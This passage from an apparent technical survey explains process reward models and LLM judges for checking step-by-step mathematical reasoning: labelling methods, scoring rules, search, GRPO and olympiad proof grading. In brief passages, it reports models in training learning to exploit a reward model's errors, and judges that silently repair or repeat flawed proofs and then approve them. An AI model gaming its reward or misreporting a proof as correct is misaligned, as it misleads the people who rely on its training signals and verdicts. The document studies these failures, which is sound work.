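Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this compute with OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. The completer starts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half.

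In the paper's illustration, a quarter of the rollouts started after step 4 succeed, as do half of those started after step 6, but none started after step 7 succeeds. The method therefore places the first error at step 7 after testing three positions. For a solution of M steps with k rollouts at each tested position, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM. A 16-step solution with eight rollouts per position needs about 32 rollouts instead of 128.

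OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree so later searches can start from them. It produced 15 million labelled examples, while labelling every step separately produced 200,000 with the same amount of computation. Halving alone would reduce the work only about fourfold on a 16-step solution, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

The search relies on rollouts giving no false positives or negatives. If the completer recovers from a mistake in the first half, that whole half is labeled correct and the search moves to the second half, so one misleading result can mislabel several steps. Luo and colleagues reduce this noise by leaving out questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. Leaving out such questions does not help with Chain A, where rollouts from every point would lead to 1/4 and the search would find no error.

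Two later methods adjust the procedure. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) starts the search for the first error at the position predicted from the problem's difficulty. Difficulty and the position of the first error were strongly correlated in 22,000 flawed solutions. *Athena* (2025) keeps only labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This should remove many valid but difficult steps from which only the strong completer can finish the solution, but it would keep the wrong label on A2, because both completers can copy 1/4.

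### Labels from a stronger model

A developer can also ask a capable language model whether each step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared this method with rollouts on the same 860,000 solutions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They also trained reward models on the original Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K.

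The models were tested on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score, unlike the usual one, is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct solution. The last column below gives the share of correct answers when each reward model chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven test sets.

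| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | F1, average of four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge, new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

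Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the labelling method. There, rollouts did better on easy problems and the judge on hard ones. The human labels gave the best average F1 with the least data, but they cover different solutions, which may explain some of that advantage. The order is almost reversed in the last column, which counts only final answers, so a reward model isn't penalized there for choosing a chain like A. None of the four models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

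The results on Omni-MATH are consistent with the concern about difficult valid steps. The model trained on the new rollout labels passed only 54.4% of sound solutions, while the judge-trained model passed 95.4%. But rollout labels don't always make a model too strict. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels passed 95.0% of sound solutions and found the first error in only 4.0% of flawed ones.

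Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods through consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The filter would remove chain A, because a competent judge would flag A2 and the rollouts did not. This removes a misleading label, but it also removes an example of a right answer with a flawed step. Zhang and colleagues' released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data, still found the error in 56.0% of 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind. Models built from the same base found it in 28.2% after training on PRM800K and 1.2% after training on Math-Shepherd data. The filtered model must have learned something about invalid steps from chains with wrong answers that also applied to chains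 with right answers.

Filtering also affected how hard and soft rollout labels compared. Wang and colleagues had found no substantial difference between them, while Luo and colleagues had found soft labels more accurate, at 70.1% against 63.3% on a small test set. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step adds noise. This is a good argument if the aim is to measure validity, but the fraction of rollouts that succeed is the relevant quantity when the aim is to predict success.

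A judge's labels are also less dependable when the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a model to label the steps of chains that search for documents and then answer a question. In a sample of 50 chains, the researchers' own labels agreed with the model's on 84% of steps. A second audit compared the model's labels with those of a frontier model. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The researchers attribute the low agreement on reasoning to the fact that judging whether a thought adds useful new information is subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, so the 0.12 is uncertain.

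### Labels from formal tools

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that labels from a stronger model merely pass on that model's abilities. In their method, FOVER, a language model writes solutions in a formal language, and logic-checking software labels each step. The solver Z3 checks logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks proofs about arithmetic word problems.

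In one example, a model must decide whether C follows from three premises, which are that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The model first derives B from "A implies B" and A. The solver looks for a case in which those two premises hold and B is false. It finds none, so the step is correct. The model then derives C from B and "A implies B". The solver finds a case in which those two premises hold and C is false, so this step is incorrect.

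That second inference resembles A2. C follows from the original premises, but not from the ones the step cites. Rollouts would probably give the step a good label because the final answer is right, but the solver rejects it. FOVER also checks each step without considering whether earlier steps were right. In a formal version of Chain C, it would accept C3 as a valid inference from C1 and C2, whereas Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark it incorrect.

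FOVER's training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues used it to train two small models, then tested them on ordinary mathematical solutions from ProcessBench. The chance that a correct step scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for the model based on Llama 3.1 and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the one based on Qwen 2.5. The gains were much smaller when the models chose among seven solutions to informal maths problems: 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points.

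The benefit on unrelated tasks was uneven. On three reasoning tasks about schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting, average accuracy rose by 6 points with the Llama model but by only 1 point with the Qwen model. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the Qwen model did not improve on average. Formal labels can also make a model too strict. In one solution, the Llama model lowered its score for a step to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, even though the rounding did not harm the answer.

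Experiments are needed to show whether a model trained on formal steps judges English prose correctly. *VeriBound* (2026) points out that no theoretical bound existed on the errors such a model might make on prose, and aims to provide one.

### Labels from repeated checking

Rahman and colleagues get step labels without people, formal tools or reference answers. In their method, ScalePRM, a language model checks the same solution 16 times, and each step gets the majority verdict. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

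On ProcessBench, a model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check per solution and 66.4 when they came from a single check with the reference answer visible. Seeing the answer therefore helped less than repeating the check. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biases the checking model toward accepting flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejecting sound steps when it is wrong. In Chain A, a checking model that knows 1/4 is correct could more easily overlook the cancelled sixes.

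A majority vote removes only mistakes that vary from one check to the next. If each check were right on 76% of steps and the errors were independent, a majority of 16 would be right more than 97% of the time. The observed 89% suggests that the model repeats some mistakes, although some disagreements may come from errors in the human labels. Rahman and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, so it is unclear how much repeating the check helps when the criterion is vague.

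### What the labels cost and what they measure

The table compares the work needed for a ten-step solution, using eight rollouts per tested position and 16 repeated checks.

| Source of labels | What a good label means | Work for a ten-step solution | Likely label for A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The step is valid and, under some rules, useful | A skilled person reads as far as the first error | Bad |
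| Rollouts | The completer can still reach the right answer | A reference answer and 80 completions, or about 32 with binary search | Good |
| Stronger model | That model considers the step correct | One check by a large model | Bad, if the model notices |
| Consensus filtering | The judge and the rollouts agree | A reference answer, the rollouts and a judge's check | None, if the judge notices |
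| Formal tools | The step follows under formal rules | One formal solution from a language model, then a run of the tool | None, unless someone formalises the chain |
| Repeated checking | Most checks consider the step correct | 16 checks by a language model | Bad, if most checks notice |

Human labels are also imperfect. Kamoi and colleagues note that ProcessBench discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because annotators agreed too little. Rollouts avoid human annotation, but they need questions with known answers that a program can compare with the model's. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out open-ended tasks unless someone adapts the method. Formal tools apply even more narrowly, because they can label only what a model has written in their formal language.

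## How process reward models score steps and what the scores are used for

Developers can use labelled steps to train a model that scores unlabelled ones. The most common kind is a discriminative process reward model (PRM), which outputs only a number for each step. Other PRMs write a critique before giving a score, which takes more computation.

### From a partial chain to a score

A discriminative PRM is usually a language model with a scoring head, a layer that outputs one number, in place of the layer that predicts the next token. For a question x and steps s₁ to s_t, Zheng and colleagues write the score of step t as

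r_t = σ(f(x, s₁ … s_t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The raw output f can be any number, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A raw output of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a special token at the end of every step and trains the model to classify the step at that point. A standard language model computes each position from the preceding text only, so one pass over a finished chain gives all the scores. *TrajSelector* (2025) reuses computation from the generating model by giving its scorer that model's internal state at the last token of each step.

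This procedure does not look anything up, so the model can give C2 a low score only if it has retained from its training that Einstein did not die aged 86.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For a step with label y and score r, it is

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. With a soft label of 0.375, the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.375, so a PRM trained on soft rollout labels learns to predict a success rate.

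A pairwise loss requires only a preference between two steps or partial chains. If u is preferred to v, the model assigns that preference a probability of σ(f(u) − f(v)), where f is the model's raw score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Raw scores of 2 for u and 1 for v give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither figure, so this loss trains a model to rank steps but doesn't set a score above which a step counts as correct.

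Turning such scores into a verdict requires a threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares several PRMs on ProcessBench, chooses the threshold for three models by taking the one with the highest F1 on the benchmark's MATH problems. This method requires labelled chains of the relevant kind.

Some PRMs have two scoring heads, one for whether the step is correct and one for the chance of reaching the right answer. Liu and colleagues give BiRM and DuaShepherd as examples. Step A2 cancels the sixes in 16/64, which is invalid but gives the correct value of 1/4, so the first head should score it low and the second should score it high.

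### From step scores to a chain score

Choosing between whole chains requires combining each chain's step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a flawed chain 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, and gives 0.93 to every step of a sound 20-step chain. Four common rules for combining the scores do not all select the same chain.

| Rule | Flawed chain, 4 steps | Sound chain, 20 steps | Preferred chain |
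|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.93 | Sound |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.23 | Flawed |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.93 | Sound |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.93 | Flawed |

The product ranks the flawed chain higher because twenty slightly low scores reduce it more than one very low score does. That ranking would be reasonable if each score were an accurate probability that the step is correct given the steps before it. The product would then be the probability that the chain contains no error, and chains with twenty steps at 0.93 would contain 1.4 errors on average. Here, however, the PRM scores correct steps too low, and multiplying the scores compounds these underestimates.

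The minimum doesn't compound small doubts, but it depends entirely on one score. If a PRM wrongly scores 2% of sound steps below 0.5, independently of one another, about 8% of sound four-step chains and 33% of sound 20-step chains will contain such a step. The mean has the opposite weakness, since a long chain can dilute an error. A 20-step chain with one step at 0.40 and the rest at 0.98 has a mean of 0.95, so it ranks above the sound chain.

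Using only the last score suits PRMs trained on rollouts, because their estimate of success after the last step already reflects the whole chain. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for rollout-trained PRMs, and that the reverse held for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar contrast between human and rollout labels. However, a PRM used this way acts as an outcome reward model and would pass Chain A.

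Researchers don't always match the rule for combining step scores to the way the steps were labeled. Zeng and colleagues, whose labels came from a language model judge, got their best results with the minimum, as expected. But *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for Math-Shepherd and the minimum for OmegaPRM, both rollout-based methods, because earlier papers did so. A published difference between two PRMs may therefore be partly due to the combining rule.

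### Choosing among finished solutions

In best-of-N selection, a model samples N solutions and the user keeps the one with the highest chain score. Weighted voting instead adds up the chain scores of all solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

Suppose three of four attempts at x² = 3x make Chain B's mistake, while the other finds both solutions. A plain majority vote picks the incomplete answer. If the PRM gives the three flawed chains 0.2 each and the sound one 0.9, weighted voting picks the complete answer by 0.9 to 0.6. Best-of-N also picks it, because the sound chain has the highest score.

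Best-of-N and weighted voting can choose different answers when the PRM overrates a single chain. If four solutions with the right answer score 0.5 each and one with a wrong answer scores 0.9, best-of-N picks the wrong answer, while weighted voting picks the right one by a total score of 2.0 to 0.9. *SCAN* (2025), which trains PRMs on denoised rollout labels, reports better results from weighting votes by each solution's minimum step score than from picking the solution with the highest minimum.

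### Guiding a search

A PRM can also score unfinished chains, so it can guide a model during generation. In beam search, the model samples, say, 16 opening steps and the PRM scores them. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, samples four continuations of each, and repeats until the chains are complete. A greedy version samples several candidates for the next step and keeps the best one. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial chains and returns to promising branches. Zeng and colleagues found that tree search did better than beam search on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, and that both did better than majority voting.

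*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares best-of-eight selection with greedy search over eight candidates per step. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics test sets.

| PRM | Best of eight | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 44.9% |
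| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| R-PRM-7B (writes a critique) | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| GPRM-4B (writes a critique) | 50.1% | 55.0% |

A single attempt scored 41.0%, and a majority vote over eight attempts scored 48.0%. At least one of the eight was right in 61.4% of cases, which is the most any selector could have achieved. None of the five score-only PRMs beat the majority vote, and all five did worse in the search than in selection. This is probably because greedy search can't go back, so one bad score for a good step rules out that route for the rest of the solution. In best-of-eight selection, the PRM scores all eight complete solutions before any is rejected.

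### Rewarding progress

A search that keeps the partial chains most likely to succeed can favour bad steps taken from good positions. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 55%, and another raises it from 20% to 40%. A PRM that predicts success ranks the harmful step higher.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose instead scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If Q is the chance of success after a step and V the chance before it, progress is A = Q − V, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. The harmful step gets −0.05 and the helpful one +0.20. They add this progress, weighted by α, to the chance of success, so that the search still partly depends on how good the position is.

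The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and show that it should differ from the model being trained. Measuring progress with the trained model's own completions adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. Measured progress is also small with a very strong prover, which succeeds from almost any point in the solution, and with a very weak one, which almost always fails.

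One way to build a prover is to have the model being trained make K attempts and keep the best. If a step raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20%, it raises the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds from 34% to 59%, which makes the step's value easier to see. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 97% to almost 100%. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that values of K above 1 helped if they weren't too large.

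PRMs trained to predict this kind of progress were tested with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search guided by these PRMs was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Some of that gain may come from the search itself, since the comparison changes both the reward model and the procedure for using it.

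The reinforcement learning result is easier to interpret. The model in training receives a reward for each step as well as for the final answer, which gives it more information about where a long solution went right or wrong. Training with progress rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with outcome rewards and produced final accuracy more than 6% higher. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

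Progress still does not test whether a step is valid. A prover that can already simplify 16/64 succeeds both before and after A2, so the step would score about zero, as would a valid step in its place. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they aim for a higher rate of right answers, and they argue that a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer.

### Step scores from outcome labels

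A PRM can do without step labels altogether. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start from two copies of a language model, train one of them and leave the other unchanged as a reference. The reward for a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference assign to the text, and β is a constant. Training pushes this reward up for solutions with right answers and down for the others, so it needs only outcome labels.

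The step scores follow from the form of the reward. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and the part of the sum that belongs to step t can serve as that step's score:

r_t = β log (π(s_t | x, s₁ … s_{t−1}) / π_ref(s_t | x, s₁ … s_{t−1})).

With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a step gets a score of −0.15 if the trained copy assigns it one-twentieth of the probability that the reference model does. They prove that the running total of these scores is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's continuations would receive. This total lies between the plain average, which corresponds to soft rollout labels, and the maximum, which corresponds to hard ones. The proof concerns the learned reward, so how well the scores track actual correctness still depends on how well the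 model has learned to predict it.

Yuan and colleagues trained such implicit PRMs on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. In best-of-N selection on MATH, these PRMs beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd while using about 1/38 as much training data (according to the paper's abstract) or computation (according to its body). Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them further. Scoring normally requires running both the trained model and its reference copy, but dropping the reference reduced accuracy little or not at all when the starting model had already been through preference training.

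PRIME applies the idea to reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it derives step rewards from outcome labels in this way and keeps updating the reward model on solutions from the language model being trained. If the PRM were fixed, those solutions would become less and less like its training data as the language model changed, and the language model could learn to exploit the PRM's errors. The updates use only outcome labels, so they need no new annotation. But an implicit PRM's training gives it no more basis for rejecting A2 than an outcome reward model has.

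### Outside mathematics

Most PRMs are trained on mathematical solutions and transfer poorly to other subjects. Zeng and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, by sampling 16 solutions per question from a small Llama model and comparing weighted voting with a plain majority vote. Weighted voting with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised accuracy on mathematics questions by 4.80 percentage points, from 62.40% to 67.20%. The gain across all other subjects combined was 0.71 points. Physics and chemistry, which involve calculation, gained 2.94 and 2.00 points, while law and history gained only 0.35 and 0.20.

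*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) gives similar evidence for a PRM trained with step labels for mathematics and only outcome labels for everything else. The PRM consistently beat an outcome reward model when choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems. On science questions and programming tasks, the results differed between the two model sizes. The 9-billion-parameter version was better at programming but worse at science, and these results were reversed for the 32-billion version.

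Zeng and colleagues' remedy was to train a process reward model further on 84,098 solutions from many subjects, producing VersaPRM. A larger Llama model labelled the steps, with access to the reference answers. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. VersaPRM still improved on majority voting in law by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

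The training and test questions came from the same collection, so VersaPRM might simply have become familiar with the format. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on the mathematics data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The mixed version did better, and was slightly better even on mathematics. This supports their view that variety matters, but it doesn't show how well VersaPRM would perform on open-ended questions, which they leave to future work.

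### Judging a step by what follows

A PRM that reads only up to the current step can't use later steps to score it. This matters for models that correct themselves, because an exploratory step may look like an error until the correction appears. BiPRM, which Zheng and colleagues describe, adds a right-to-left pass so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones.

For each step, GPRM reads the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and the rest of the chain. It then writes an analysis of whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it serves the question, and whether its logic and calculation are right. It gives its verdict on the step after this analysis.

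Zhang, Jiao and colleagues removed parts of this input to measure their effect. Removing the later steps lowered the average F1 on ProcessBench by 16.0 points, from 72.3 to 56.3, and removing the earlier verdicts lowered it by 11.2. On PRMBench, removing the later steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

Some of the 16 points may come from access to the final answer rather than a better understanding of detours. A model given the rest of the chain also gets the answer, and an answer that looks wrong strongly suggests that some step was wrong. Access to the answer could also mislead the model on Chain A, where everything after the cancelled sixes is correct.

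GPRM's main reported result is a 5.4-point lead on ProcessBench, which is the lead of its 14-billion-parameter version over R-PRM. GenPRM-7B, which also writes critiques, scores 74.3, the same as GPRM-4B and 1.5 points below the larger GPRM. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that was not trained specifically as a verifier, scores 87.9.

Reading ahead adds little computation if the chain is already complete. It increased the number of tokens by 9.6% when diagnosing one chain and by 15.9% in best-of-eight selection. In greedy search the increase was 71.7%, because the generating model has to finish the solution from every candidate step before GPRM can judge that step. The extra computation raised accuracy in the search from 48.6% to 55.0%. However, about two thirds of GPRM-4B's lead over R-PRM in greedy search comes from two small test sets, competitions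 with 40 and 30 problems.

### What reasoning models use in training

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons in its report on the model. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek granted that PRMs help to rerank solutions and guide a search, but judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the added computation. For reasoning tasks, it instead used rules that check the final answer and the format.

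This conflicts with Setlur and colleagues' results, but they worked with much smaller models. Liu and colleagues surveyed direct comparisons and reached a conclusion close to DeepSeek's. They found that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models for selection and search when good step labels exist, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

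Other developers have mostly made the same choice. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, say that learned PRMs have seen limited use in reinforcement learning because labels are expensive and the model being trained may exploit the PRM. They know of only four papers that combine step rewards with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later models.

GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. Credit can differ between tokens in the same solution, although it appears uniform, because solutions that begin with the same words combine their credits on that shared opening. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under common training settings, the effect is the same as giving the opening the average reward of all the solutions that share it. That average is a rollout estimate of the opening's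 value, so GRPO contains a PRM that needs no separate training. In an experiment with groups of six solutions, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had shared openings.

A flaw in the hidden PRM is that training can make the opening of the best solution less likely. Suppose six solutions have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the last three share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so training makes their opening less likely. The effect also grows with the number of solutions that share the opening. Sullivan and Koller therefore divide each token's contribution by that number. With this change, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. A smaller Llama model's accuracy rose slightly in one setting and fell slightly in the other.

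When a model is trained with GRPO on checks of its final answers, individual steps receive some credit, but this credit reflects only how often those steps lead to correct answers.

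## Prompting a language model to judge a chain

Unlike a process reward model, an LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt, and it can explain its verdict in words. But a small change to the prompt can change many verdicts, and the same judge may accept a chain in one run and reject it in the next.

### Prompt formats and reference solutions

Developers mostly use four prompt formats. Chain B, which divides x² = 3x by x and loses the solution x = 0, shows how they differ.

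| Format | What the judge returns | A good result for Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect |
| First wrong step | The first faulty step, or none | B1 |
| One step at a time | A verdict on each step, given the earlier ones | B1 is wrong, B2 follows from it |
| Grade against a rubric | Points, often 0 to 7 for an olympiad proof | Some credit for x = 3, none for x = 0 |

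Judging the whole chain at once takes one call to the model, but a bare "incorrect" doesn't show whether the judge found the real fault. Asking for the first wrong step lets a person check that step, but leaves later steps unjudged. Judging each step separately takes a call per step, and the developer must then combine the verdicts. A rubric allows partial credit, but someone must write a marking scheme for each problem. Judges can also assess unfinished chains, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* that models trained as judges did this less well than process reward models. They matched outcome reward models at choosing among finished answers.

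Prompts of the same format can also differ in strictness. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model several prompts for judging whole proofs. With a lenient prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct competition proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a strict prompt called GIMO, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

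The strict prompt helped much less on problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions had the right answer. The judge accepted only 16% of the solutions with right answers, down from 75%, while the share of accepted solutions that had right answers rose only from 58% to 65%. Some of the extra rejections may have been justified, as rejecting Chain A would be.

A judge with a reference solution can compare the chain against it, while a judge without one has to work out whether each claim is true, and may have to solve the problem to do so. In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests on numerical problems, adding a rubric to a moderately strict prompt raised the share of accepted solutions that had right answers from 60% to 92%. On proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose only from 23% to 24%. The rubric probably helped less with proofs because a correct proof may look nothing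 like the reference and a flawed one may follow it closely, whereas two numbers are easy to compare. A reference answer can also bias the judge, as Rahman and colleagues found when labelling steps.

### A model checking its own steps

In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) cite a finding that GPT-3.5, when asked to verify whole solutions, accepted 98% of solutions to grade-school problems and all solutions to competition problems, whether right or wrong. They suggest that models have seen little checking in their training data and tend to repeat their own mistakes when checking their own work.

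SelfCheck therefore has the model redo each step and compare the results. It makes four separate calls:

1. The model reads the chain up to the step and describes in one sentence what the step does.
2. It picks out the earlier steps and facts that the step depends on.
3. It carries out the described action from those facts alone, without seeing the original step.
4. It compares the two versions and answers that the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

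In one example, a chain correctly reaches 6x = x² + y² and then completes the square to get a circle of radius 3/2. The model describes the step as completing the square, selects the equation before it and redoes the algebra. It gets a circle of radius 3, so the comparison returns "contradicts".

The step results give a confidence score for the whole chain:

w = 2σ(−n₋ − 0.3n₀),

where n₋ is the number of contradictions, n₀ the number of unrelated results and σ the logistic function. A chain with neither scores 1, one unrelated result lowers this to 0.85, and one contradiction lowers it to 0.54. Steps that pass add nothing, because a long chain is no more trustworthy for having many of them.

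Miao and colleagues compared several prompts on solutions to 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions, again with GPT-3.5. Balanced accuracy was 55.0% for a verdict on the whole chain, 57.2% for a single prompt per step and 66.7% for SelfCheck. A version of SelfCheck that kept the first two calls but then just asked for errors reached 63.1%, so narrowing the task contributed more than redoing the step. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so the differences between the prompts matter more now than the scores.

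SelfCheck would probably pass Chain A because it compares conclusions. Whichever way the model simplifies 16/64, it should get 1/4, which supports the conclusion of A2. SelfCheck could also pass B1, if the model describes the step as dividing by x and then divides by x itself. It has a better chance of catching the error in C2, provided the model recalls that Einstein died aged 76.

### Judging olympiad proofs

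Naik and colleagues tested six much newer models as judges of proofs that other language models had written for olympiad problems. Two were frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were smaller models with downloadable weights: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. The proofs came from three human-graded sets, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. In sets graded from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The researchers gave the judges no reference solution or problem-specific marking scheme.

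Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini at low effort. The small models scored lower than the frontier models almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. GIMO, the strict prompt from the earlier study, lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that checking line by line makes a judge miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. The same prompt had helped the Qwen model that accepted nearly everything, so a developer who changes the judge should retest the prompt.

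The study also measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs with the same prompt give the same verdict. The small models were up to 25% less consistent than the frontier ones, and even the best of them was 7.6% below the least consistent frontier setting. More reasoning effort made every model more consistent. A verdict that changes between runs is hard to rely on, but consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent.

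Naik and colleagues read the false acceptances and found two kinds of failure in all the models. In one, the judge repeats the flawed argument and approves it. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities without questioning it. In the other, the judge silently repairs the proof by inventing a missing justification, then marks the original as correct. On Chain B, a judge would repeat the flaw if it divided by x and found 3. On Chain A, it would make a silent repair if it divided 16 and 64 by 16, got 1/4 and accepted the step that cancels the sixes.

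More specific prompts can prevent many of these failures. The researchers took 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini mark the error in each, using a reference proof and a rubric. They then had Claude Code, a coding agent, write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until the model could find nearly every error with at least one of them. One prompt makes use of silent repair by telling the judge to list the changes a proof needs and to reject the proof if there are any. The model found 137 of the 140 errors with 12 prompts combined, and 108 with the strictest prompt alone. The small model could thus recognise most of the flaws, but no single prompt was enough to find them all. The researchers inspected only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's annotations, so the exact counts depend on how well it marked the rest.

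These prompts make poor judges on their own, because some of them led the model to reject as many as 37.3% of correct proofs.

### Grading proofs from 0 to 7

Grading a solution fairly is harder than accepting or rejecting it, since the judge must also decide how much a flaw matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on this task. Their main test set has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They made these by adding errors to correct solutions, where the errors should reduce the score by a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded each solution.

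The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the average squared difference between two graders' marks with the average expected if each grader assigned the same mix of marks at random. Kappa is 1 minus the first divided by the second, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts' average squared difference was about 1.2, and chance would have given about 5, so their kappa was 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other on 85%.

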